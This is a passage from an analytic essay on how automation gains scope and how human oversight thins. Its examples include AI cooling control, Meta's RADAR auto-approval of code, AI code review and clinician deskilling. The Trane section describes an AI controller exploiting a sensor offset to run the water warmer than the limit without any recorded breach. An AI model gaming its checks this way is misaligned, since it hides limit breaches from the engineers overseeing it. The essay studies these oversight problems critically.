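*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data centre operators also found that carrying out an AI system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had introduced the system in 2016 to recommend how to run the cooling, and operators vetted and carried out its recommendations. DeepMind reported that machine learning had reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but they asked whether Google could achieve similar savings without the manual work.

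By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the combination that uses the least energy within its safety constraints. VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) quotes Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, as saying that the aim was to save energy "with less operator overhead". He added that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. The staff themselves asked for the wider scope, which is an example of Rasmussen's effort gradient, and lower energy bills were a further reason for it.

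Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and around 30% better nine months later. These figures are based on the average energy needed per unit of cooling over time, so they do not show that direct control did worse than the earlier system, whose figure was "up to 40%". *AI cooling optimization* (Uptime Institute, 2026) cautions that savings figures in this field are not always comparable, though the industry still cites Google's 40% as its best-known benchmark.

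Google built eight safety mechanisms into the system. The AI discards any action it has low confidence in. It checks the rest against limits operators set, and the local control system checks them again against its own limits. If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. The old rules remain as a backup, and operators can take over at any time.

Google had also confined the AI to a narrow range of operating conditions, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Gamble and Gao then announced that Google would expand this range "as the technology matures", for greater savings. A careful engineer would start with narrow limits and widen them as evidence accumulated, but an organisation whose safety margins were gradually shrinking could describe its plans in the same words. The two would differ in what they counted as evidence of maturity. Gamble and Gao state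 that the system operates safely and dependably, and they chart its energy savings month by month, but they publish no count of broken constraints, operator overrides or automatic shutdowns.

Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used about 9% more energy in total than their computing equipment used alone, but that figure reflects all of its efficiency work, so it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a system whose recommendations human operators review and implement, with more automation planned. This conflicts with the 2018 account, so it is unclear how much of the cooling the AI now controls directly.

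### How engineers loosened the limits in two buildings

A later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane shows in more detail how such limits change. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested an AI controller on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. In the published results, it met limits on conditions such as water temperature about as often as Trane's controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments and not a broad, lasting rollout.

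The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. The building managers had never written down such limits. They could easily recognise a bad situation, but they could not list every one in advance. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. At other times the engineers noticed the old controller doing things the AI was not allowed to do, and worked with Trane to relax the limits.

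Each relaxation was reasonable because the old controller already took those actions. But this method is better at finding limits that are too tight than limits that are missing. Engineers have a reason to investigate a tight limit because it blocks the AI or wastes energy, while a missing limit may save energy until somebody notices the damage. As safeguards, control returned automatically to the old rules if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and either company could switch the AI off.

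Luo and colleagues also describe how the AI learned to run up to a limit. The cooling water was not supposed to exceed 45°F at the main sensor. A sensor inside one of the chillers read 2°F higher than the main one, so the AI could set that chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. It is useful if the main sensor was right, but if that sensor was reading low, the water was 2°F too warm and no record showed a broken limit. Rasmussen had warned of this weakness in general terms: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

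### Recent cases in gas processing and software operations

In October 2025, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that several AI agents were running autonomously at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), the companies widened the agents' scope in three phases, until the agents controlled the core process of the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa first trained and tested the agents on a simulator, and it kept the plant's existing safety functions. Early results included 10 to 15% less use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases), about 5% less use of power, and a more stable process. Operators also intervened by hand much less often. The companies count this as a benefit, and it probably is, but it also gives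 operators less of the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed.

Google's plans for its own software operations illustrate the law of stretched systems, because faster development becomes a reason to automate operations. Google's site reliability engineers (SREs) keep services such as Search and YouTube running. In *AI in SRE*, a white paper Google published in May 2026, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect AI to make software development up to four times as fast. They write that Google must let AI agents change live systems to support that pace while holding the cost of operations steady.

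The agents gain this freedom in stages. At first an engineer must approve each fix, and an agent may act alone on a well-defined type of incident only after its answers have matched expert-verified fixes often enough. Google's main agent already acts alone on minor incidents but needs approval for critical operations. The scope can also narrow again. A separate safety system sends a fix back to an engineer when the risk looks unusually high, and engineers can pause every agent at once. The white paper reports that AI assistance has shortened incidents, but gives no error rate for the fixes that agents make alone.

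Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree with Bainbridge about manual skills. They call it counterproductive to preserve skills that cannot keep up with the scale of the work, and want engineers to design the limits on AI agents instead. But the main agent hands an incident to a person when it cannot find the cause, and such incidents are likely to be hard. It passes on its full investigation history, which partly addresses Bainbridge's worry that people take over with too little information, but not her point that their skills fade.

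### How far the model can be tested

Rasmussen's model describes a tendency but gives no rate, so the insurer cannot use it to predict whether a threshold of 35 will become 50 within a year, or ever. The model is also hard to refute, because a believer can always say that an organisation with a long safe record has not reached the boundary yet. Rasmussen's main examples all ended in disaster, and there are no court reports on companies that faced the same pressures and stayed safe, so the examples cannot show how often cost pressure leads to an accident. Cook and Rasmussen call the model descriptive and acknowledge that there are few research results on how the margins move.

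Google's cooling system shows that workload can widen the scope of automation, but there is no public evidence that anyone came to harm. This fits the model, because better technology may also move the accident boundary outwards. Cook and Rasmussen accept that possibility for hospital information technology, but add that creeping margins may use up the gain. An organisation can therefore automate much more and still be safer than before, if the boundary has moved further than the organisation has.

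Not every departure from procedure is drift. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises safety specialists for treating variation in human performance as a liability to be controlled, and argues that few of their solutions would work without it. Rasmussen would probably have agreed in part, since he regarded many rule violations as rational. Counting broken rules is therefore a poor way to measure how close an organisation is to an accident.

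In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, builds on Rasmussen's work with an account that is easier to check in advance. She treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints. A person or machine that controls a process needs the means to act on it, feedback about its state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Leveson also expects systems to migrate towards higher risk, but she thinks organisations can anticipate and detect this.

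Suppose the insurer's constraint is that no more than 1% of automatic payments may be wrong. Using Leveson's approach, an investigator would ask who is responsible for meeting it, whether that person can lower the risk threshold, and how they would learn that errors had reached 2%. If nobody checks paid claims, the insurer has no control over the error rate, even if the rate is low. The investigator can establish this without waiting for an accident or estimating the speed of drift. Leveson's approach does not show whether 1% is the right limit, which depends on what the errors cost.

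The insurer can also measure its safety more easily than a nuclear plant can. Rasmussen distinguishes frequent, small accidents, which an organisation can count to measure its safety, from rare catastrophes, for which it has to rely on analysis in advance. Wrong payments of A$250 are the first kind, so the insurer could find its boundary by checking a few hundred claims. Rasmussen thought that making boundaries visible was the most promising approach in general. He suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a wide margin, because pressure is likely to reduce the margin unpredictably.

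## What happened to code review when AI multiplied the code?

Before a change joins a company's shared code, it usually goes through code review, in which a second engineer reads it, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. AI tools have made changes much quicker to write, but people still read at the same speed, so the work waiting for reviewers has grown much faster than the number of reviewers.

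The most detailed record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at an unnamed mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity as the number of changes merged into the shared code per engineer per month, so engineers came closer to the target whenever review held up fewer changes.

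The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. They also checked whether developers had inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

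The number of active developers grew too, so the total volume of changes rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For about half of all changes, both before and after, the only human review was an approval without a comment.

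The table applies these percentages to 100 changes at the start and to the 310 that replaced them. The results are approximate because the percentages and volumes may not start from the same month.

| Human review of the change | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |
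| All changes | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |

The engineers commented on more changes than before, but this accounted for less than half of the growth. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

The company's speed figures improved partly because a smaller share of its changes went through careful human review. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes came to take 66 hours or more from start to finish, but this figure fell in early 2026. For changes that received a human review with comments, the equivalent figure was 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

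The target's own role in this is harder to establish. Output barely changed when the target was announced and rose mainly as individual developers used AI more. The comparison between developers also covers only output, and He and colleagues present the changes in review as a description of one company. A company with the same tools and no target might have had the same shortage of reviewers. But the target gave managers a figure that could double while human review shrank.

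### What reverts and follow-up fixes can miss

He and colleagues looked for signs that weaker review had let more faulty code through. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Within a week of merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code 5.3 percentage points more often, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

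This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the lost review did no harm, because both measures depend on somebody noticing a fault and acting on it. The test of follow-up fixes covers only repairs by the original author within 14 days, so it misses faults that another engineer repairs, that appear after a month, or that customers put up with. Code that works today but is hard to maintain would not appear in either measure.

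The test also compares AI-written changes with other changes, which doesn't directly measure whether review matters. If thinner review let more faults into both kinds of code equally, the difference between them would still be zero.

The growth in bug fixes does point towards more faults. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, while all changes had grown 1.8-fold. This would raise the share of changes that fix bugs from about 14% to about 20%. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug records, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. AI tools also write clearer titles for changes, which makes fixes easier to identify and may explain part of the increase.

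### When approval becomes a formality

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that human approval loses its meaning once changes arrive much faster than people can check them. They define a responsibility vacuum as a situation where a decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity means being able to work out what a change does and how it could fail in the time available.

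The argument starts from the same comparison of workload and reviewer time as Naito's inequality. When reviewers have enough time, they read the code and their approval reflects what they found. When they have far too little, the rules still require an approval, and they give it because the automated tests have passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review". Either way, the company's records show a name and an approval beside each change.

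Adding automated tests helps catch errors, but Romanchuk and Bondar think it also makes the vacuum worse. A reviewer who has ten minutes and sees a long list of passed tests will probably spend less of that time reading the code. If the change later causes an outage, the reviewer can say that the tests passed, and the tests did check everything engineers had specified, but nobody involved understood the change.

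Romanchuk and Bondar see three solutions. An organisation can limit the number of changes to what people can check. It can make somebody responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each change. Or it can openly let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. Better tests and better-trained reviewers would only raise the number of changes at which the problem begins.

The paper makes a conceptual argument without data, and the software company's experience supports only part of it. If each reviewer can properly examine only a limited number of changes, commented reviews per person should stay flat while silent approvals account for the extra reviews, and this is what happened. But Romanchuk and Bondar also expect a sharp transition beyond which no real checking can survive, whereas reviewers at the company kept writing as many commented reviews as before. They also did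 not simply approve AI-written code. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

A silent approval also doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful, since someone can read a ten-line fix closely and have nothing to add. Reviewers silently approved half of the company's changes even before the surge. A rise in silent approvals per reviewer is therefore a reason to check how well people are reviewing, but not proof that they are reviewing less carefully.

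Studies that follow individual reviewers give some evidence that people become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds that approvals rise with experience and that time explains almost none of the rise, but it did not find the drop in comment effort that it had predicted. As with a low override rate, rising approvals may reflect either carelessness or well-founded trust.

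Evidence from open-source projects, whose code is public, partly shows the opposite trend. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the merged changes by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual level for human-written changes. At the software company, the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%. Open-source contributors seldom have an output target, which might explain some of the contrast, though neither study tests this.

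The results also depend heavily on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' changes in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts, and less if not.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes received no review from a person or a machine. That figure seems to depend heavily on which projects use AI agents. In projects with both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human-written changes. A dashboard that counts human comments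 would include these instructions as human oversight.

### How much an AI reviewer catches

Teams that replace human reviewers with AI still have their code reviewed, and AI reviewers have improved quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found only afterwards. The best AI reviewer identified 71.9% of all the bugs in its first five comments, taking about ten minutes and costing $2.97 per change. The best model from five months earlier found 47.7%.

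On these tasks, human review alone misses 500 bugs, the AI reviewer alone misses 281, and the two together miss 179. An organisation with only human review would therefore catch more bugs by switching entirely to AI, but one that already used both would miss 57% more if it dropped its human reviewers. Yang and colleagues built the test with equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, so the figure for human review is not a general measure of how good people are at it.

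AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on the private code of one large company. Fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the change itself, and finding the rest required knowledge of the wider system. Human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI was better at finding severe bugs. The test cannot include bugs that nobody has found yet. Its code changes date from 2015 onwards, so people probably wrote most of them, and the test may not measure how well AI reviewers catch mistakes in AI-written code.

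Many organisations now use AI both to write code and to review it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 14% said they had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the finding that 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. If an agent has misunderstood what a change is for, it may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the change, in which case the review adds little protection.

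### Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Meta had the same shortage of reviewers on a much larger scale. Within a year, the changes people submitted became 105.9% longer and each developer submitted 51% more of them per month, so the amount of code per developer roughly tripled. Nagappan attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

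Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets some code changes, or "diffs" as Meta calls them, go live without a human reviewer. This comes close to Romanchuk and Bondar's option of openly letting the system decide, and it at least avoids asking people to approve changes they have no time to read. The checks a change must pass depend on where it came from.

| Source of the change | Conditions for skipping human review |
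|---|---|
| Fixed mechanical rule | Engineers have approved the rule itself; no separate AI review of each change |
| AI-written bulk edit | Approved source, basic exclusions, risk score and AI reviewer |
| AI agent following a preset task | As for a bulk edit, plus 60 days without an incident, few reverts or rejections, and a daily limit |
| Human author | Eligible author, no excluded code, risk score and AI reviewer, then stricter criteria to waive a later review as well |

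The basic exclusions cover open-source code, code subject to US financial reporting law, and changes that require additional reviews. The risk score ranks changes by percentile, based on a model's prediction of how likely each change is to cause a production incident. At a threshold of 25, only the safest quarter qualify. The default for human authors is the safest 5%, while trusted AI tasks can use the safest 50% and other AI sources the safest 20%. Each part of Meta can choose its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score effectively no longer filters their changes.

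The AI reviewer then checks the code for safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security weaknesses. It approves a change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

Meta has other safeguards. Approved changes from bots wait for a set time before they go live, and a person can still reject them. Engineers can pause a use of RADAR that causes incidents, and they have permanently blocked some AI tasks. Meta also releases software in stages, so a fault may be found before it reaches everyone.

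By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the shared code. It was handling up to 25,000 changes a day. The approval rate rose to 60.31% after Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, but Nagappan doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. The changes RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate.

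Nagappan also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which cannot be literal because a fall of 100% would already bring the time to zero. If it means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction was about 77%. Simple, low-risk changes probably close faster whoever reviews them, so some of that difference would exist anyway.

### Is a fiftieth of the incidents evidence of safety?

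RADAR selects changes because they seem safe, so they should cause fewer incidents than the rest under any kind of review. The incident rate is therefore not strong evidence that these changes did not need a human reviewer.

An illustration in Nagappan's paper shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 100,000 changes cause an incident, the 10,000 flagged changes contain 60 of these, a rate of 0.6%, and the other 90,000 contain 40, a rate of about 0.044%. The incident rate is therefore 13.5 times lower among the unflagged changes, regardless of who reviews them.

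Earlier data from Meta show the same effect in practice. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested a previous version of the score on 181,052 changes, of which 305 caused severe incidents. The half with higher risk scores contained 84.6% of the incidents, so its incident rate was 5.5 times that of the other half. Meta's changes normally went through human review at the time, so removing review cannot explain the gap.

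RADAR does not divide changes at exactly these points, so neither 13.5 nor 5.5 measures how much its selection contributes. Its other filters also favour safe changes. An AI task must have gone 60 days without an incident, which selects directly on the outcome that Meta later reports. If the risk score made the eligible changes 13.5 times safer and the other filters made them another 3.7 times safer, selection alone would account for the whole factor of fifty, but it is not possible to tell from the published figures whether it does.

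Another difficulty is that the two rates for the RADAR group may not describe automatic approval alone. Nagappan calculates them over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, but RADAR landed only 62% of those changes, and some of the others probably went on to a human reviewer.

The published figures also cannot show whether relaxing the threshold was safe, because they combine changes reviewed under the old and new thresholds. Suppose RADAR reviewed 400,000 changes under the old threshold, with nine incidents, and 135,000 under the new one, also with nine. The incident rate would have roughly tripled, but the combined rate would still be one incident in about 30,000 changes, about a fiftieth of the 0.17% rate in Abreu and colleagues' data. Judging the new threshold would require the incident rate among the changes it let in, between the 25th and 50th percentiles.

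Nagappan acknowledges much of this. The paper states that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted, and that other alterations may have coincided with the new threshold. It also warns that engineers can fix a fault without recording an incident, and that linking an incident to one change can be difficult. It still concludes that the relaxed threshold increased automation "without degrading safety", and suggests that organisations can relax strict thresholds step by step as their confidence grows. Without separate figures for each step, this approach can also gradually reduce the safety margin.

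Meta still has a reasonable case for automating these changes. The harm from skipping review depends on how many incidents remain, which may be very few. If other changes cause incidents at a rate of 0.17%, RADAR's 535,290 changes would have caused about 18. Reviewing all of them by hand for ten minutes each would take about 89,000 hours. Even if reviewers caught every incident, that would be nearly 5,000 hours per incident. Selection does not weaken this argument, because the argument concerns only the changes RADAR handled. It depends, however, on the true incident rate, which Nagappan does not publish, and it leaves out faults too small to count as incidents.

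Meta's experts also examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is awkwardly worded. If so, restoring human review would have prevented even less than the calculation allows. But people at the company made this judgement after the event, and no comparable changes with human review were available to test it.

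Human review has benefits that incident and revert rates don't measure, such as engineers learning about each other's code. Nagappan considers losing this learning acceptable for now, because RADAR handles changes unlike the ones people typically review, but expects that this could change as RADAR covers more of those.

### What random assignment would show

Meta could measure what human review adds by sending a random sample of the changes that pass all of RADAR's checks to a human reviewer before they go live. Random selection would make the two groups about equally risky, so a lasting difference in reverts or incidents would be the effect of human review. If the group without human review had twice as many reverts, Meta could estimate the harm that review would have prevented and compare it with the cost of review. If a large trial showed almost no difference, Meta would have much better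 evidence for automatic approval than it has now.

Incidents are rare, which makes the comparison difficult in practice. The table shows roughly how many changes each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting that human review halves the rate, at the usual 5% significance level. The revert rate is an assumption because Meta has not published one.

| Outcome | Rate without added human review | Changes in each group |
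|---|---|---|
| Incidents, at a fiftieth of 0.17% | 0.0034% | 1.4 million |
| Incidents, at the rate of the safer half in Abreu and colleagues' data | 0.05% | 90,000 |
| Reverts, at a third of an assumed 1% | 0.33% | 14,000 |

A trial based on RADAR's overall incident rate would need 1.4 million human reviews, which would defeat the purpose of automation. A trial based on reverts would need about 14,000 reviews, or about 2,300 hours at ten minutes each. Meta could also concentrate on changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, where incidents should be more common and where it has to decide on the threshold.

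The human reviewers would provide useful results before any incident occurred. Meta could record the override rate and have engineers check whether the reviewers' objections were sound. Ideally, Meta would not tell reviewers that RADAR had already approved a change, since they might then silently approve it. Reviewers would also need enough time, since results from overloaded reviewers tend to favour automation.

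Meta has the means to run such a trial. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes three randomised experiments there on software that suggests who should review a change. One experiment covered 82,000 changes. In another, assigning a named reviewer to changes that had gone only to a team cut time in review by 11.6%. The researchers also checked how long reviewers spent looking at changes and found no sign of rushing. They concluded that results from historical data can differ from those of live experiments, and called for more experiments on tools in use.

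*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that in July 2023 Google gave about half of its developers, chosen at random, an AI tool that comments on coding practices. The researchers found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much active time developers spent on them, or how many rounds of comments they needed, and coding became slightly faster. They concluded that the tool had no adverse effects, and Google released it to all developers that October. The risk was low because the tool only added comments to human review. But if Meta measured only those outcomes in a trial of RADAR, it would learn how much time automatic approval saves without learning anything about the bugs it lets through.

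## Why are measures of harm so often missing?

An insurer can see what its reviews cost because payroll records the hours. To find out how often its software pays claims wrongly, it has to pay someone to check, and many organisations never do. This is partly carelessness, but harm can be hard to count even when an organisation wants to. At least one American bank counted it for several years, found a great deal, and then stopped.

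### Rare errors take very large samples to rule out

Suppose a system decides each case wrongly with probability p, and someone checks n cases and finds no errors. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. If a given error rate would make a clean run less than 5% likely, the checker can reasonably rule that rate out. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

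n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons in the form 3/n, which they credit to Hanley. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can be 95% confident only that its risk is below 3%.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Staff time at 12 minutes each |
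|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60,000 hours |

If the cases include a single error, the number needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. The imaginary insurer pays 400 food claims a month automatically, so it would need more than six years to accumulate 30,000 of them. Its engineers would probably retrain the risk model long before then, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each new version.

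An organisation can usually choose between automation and review without knowing its error rate that precisely. It only needs to know whether r × p × L is less than c, in which case automation is better. If auditors catch the same share of errors as reviewers, an audit of n cases that finds no errors shows that r × p is below 3/n. The audit therefore has to cover 3 × L ÷ c cases. At c per case, it costs 3 × L, or three times the loss from a single error.

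For food claims of A$250, that means checking 63 claims at a cost of about A$750. An insurer unsure whether to automate such claims could find out in two days. For an error that would do $10 million of damage, the same audit costs $30 million, and few managers would pay for it. Audits often cost more than this, because even a good system can make an error during the audit. In the four-band example, the company is right to automate its low-risk band, but a $12,000 audit of that band would finish without an error only 38% of the time.

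### Outcomes that come to light only under review

A company can hold years of records and still be unable to learn its error rate from them. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, using the example of bail. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can say whether an algorithm that favoured release would have been right.

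Comparing the jailed defendants with similar ones who went free does not fully solve this. Judges notice things that never reach the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so two people with identical files may differ in whatever made the judge hesitate. Statistical methods can recover some of the missing information. D'Amour discusses a set of them by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them on real criminal justice decisions.

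Expanding automation makes the problem worse. If the insurer raises its risk threshold from 20 to 35, engineers who later retrain the risk model will have no fresh corrections for claims scoring between 20 and 35. Complaints still reveal some errors, but customers are far more likely to complain about a refused claim than an overpayment, so a company that relies on complaints will miss most overpayments.

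The harm that reviewers prevent is just as hard to find in the records. Suppose that 10% of the 600 claims that go to handlers each month would otherwise lead to a wrong payment of A$250, and that handlers catch 48 of these 60. Review then costs the insurer A$7,200 a month and saves it A$12,000. The budget shows the cost but not the saving, because the claims system stores only the final amount and the wrong payments never happened. If the insurer abolished these reviews, its total payments would rise by A$12,000 a month, but the rise would be hard to notice because a single storm would change the total by much more.

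The insurer could cheaply record the system's proposal alongside the handler's decision. That would at least give it an override rate.

### What a low override rate can mean

Overrides include the system's errors that reviewers catch and also the correct decisions that they needlessly change. If f is the share of correct decisions that reviewers change, then

override rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f.

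An organisation that knows only the left-hand side cannot work out the three unknowns on the right. In each row of the table, reviewers override 100 of 10,000 decisions, so the rate is 1%.

| System and reviewers | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct decisions changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 125 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
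| Excellent system, reviewers who meddle | 10 | 8 | 92 | 94 |

A manager who sees 1% and removes the reviewers would be making a sensible choice in the bottom row, but in the middle row would be giving up on review when the problem is that nobody is doing it properly.

Reviewers may also agree with a system while doubting it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI system has to defend that decision. Agreeing can seem less risky. If so, the override rate depends partly on the consequences reviewers face for overriding, and an organisation could lower it just by asking them to justify each override in writing. Separating these explanations requires someone to recheck a sample of cases without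 knowing what the system decided.

### Losses that arrive late

Some harm from automation appears only after years, or only when the system fails. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described does no damage while the machine works, and the organisation's results may be better than ever.

Until recently there was little direct evidence of such a loss in AI-assisted work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived,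 and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised, and its critics proposed other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter to the journal that published the study, describes a similar possibility as "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot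 growths may put less effort into searching each frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues regard this as harmful only if hospitals fail to keep up the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials.

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

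| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with the software was statistically significant. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a loss of about five percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a moderate decline. The Polish doctors were also using the software in other examinations during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian trial tested doctors after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary and that doctors may recover once they work unaided. That would be reassuring about long-term skill, but less so about a sudden software failure, which would give doctors no time to recover.

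Neither study settles whether AI makes doctors worse, but the Polish one shows how easily a hospital could miss such a decline. Budzyń and colleagues could detect one only because the doctors still did 648 examinations without the software. A hospital that always used the software would have no unassisted examinations for comparison. In their reply in the same journal, Budzyń and colleagues also point out that the decline could distort randomised trials. If doctors in the unassisted group have lost skill through using the software elsewhere, the software will look more helpful than it is.

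### When only one of two tasks earns a reward

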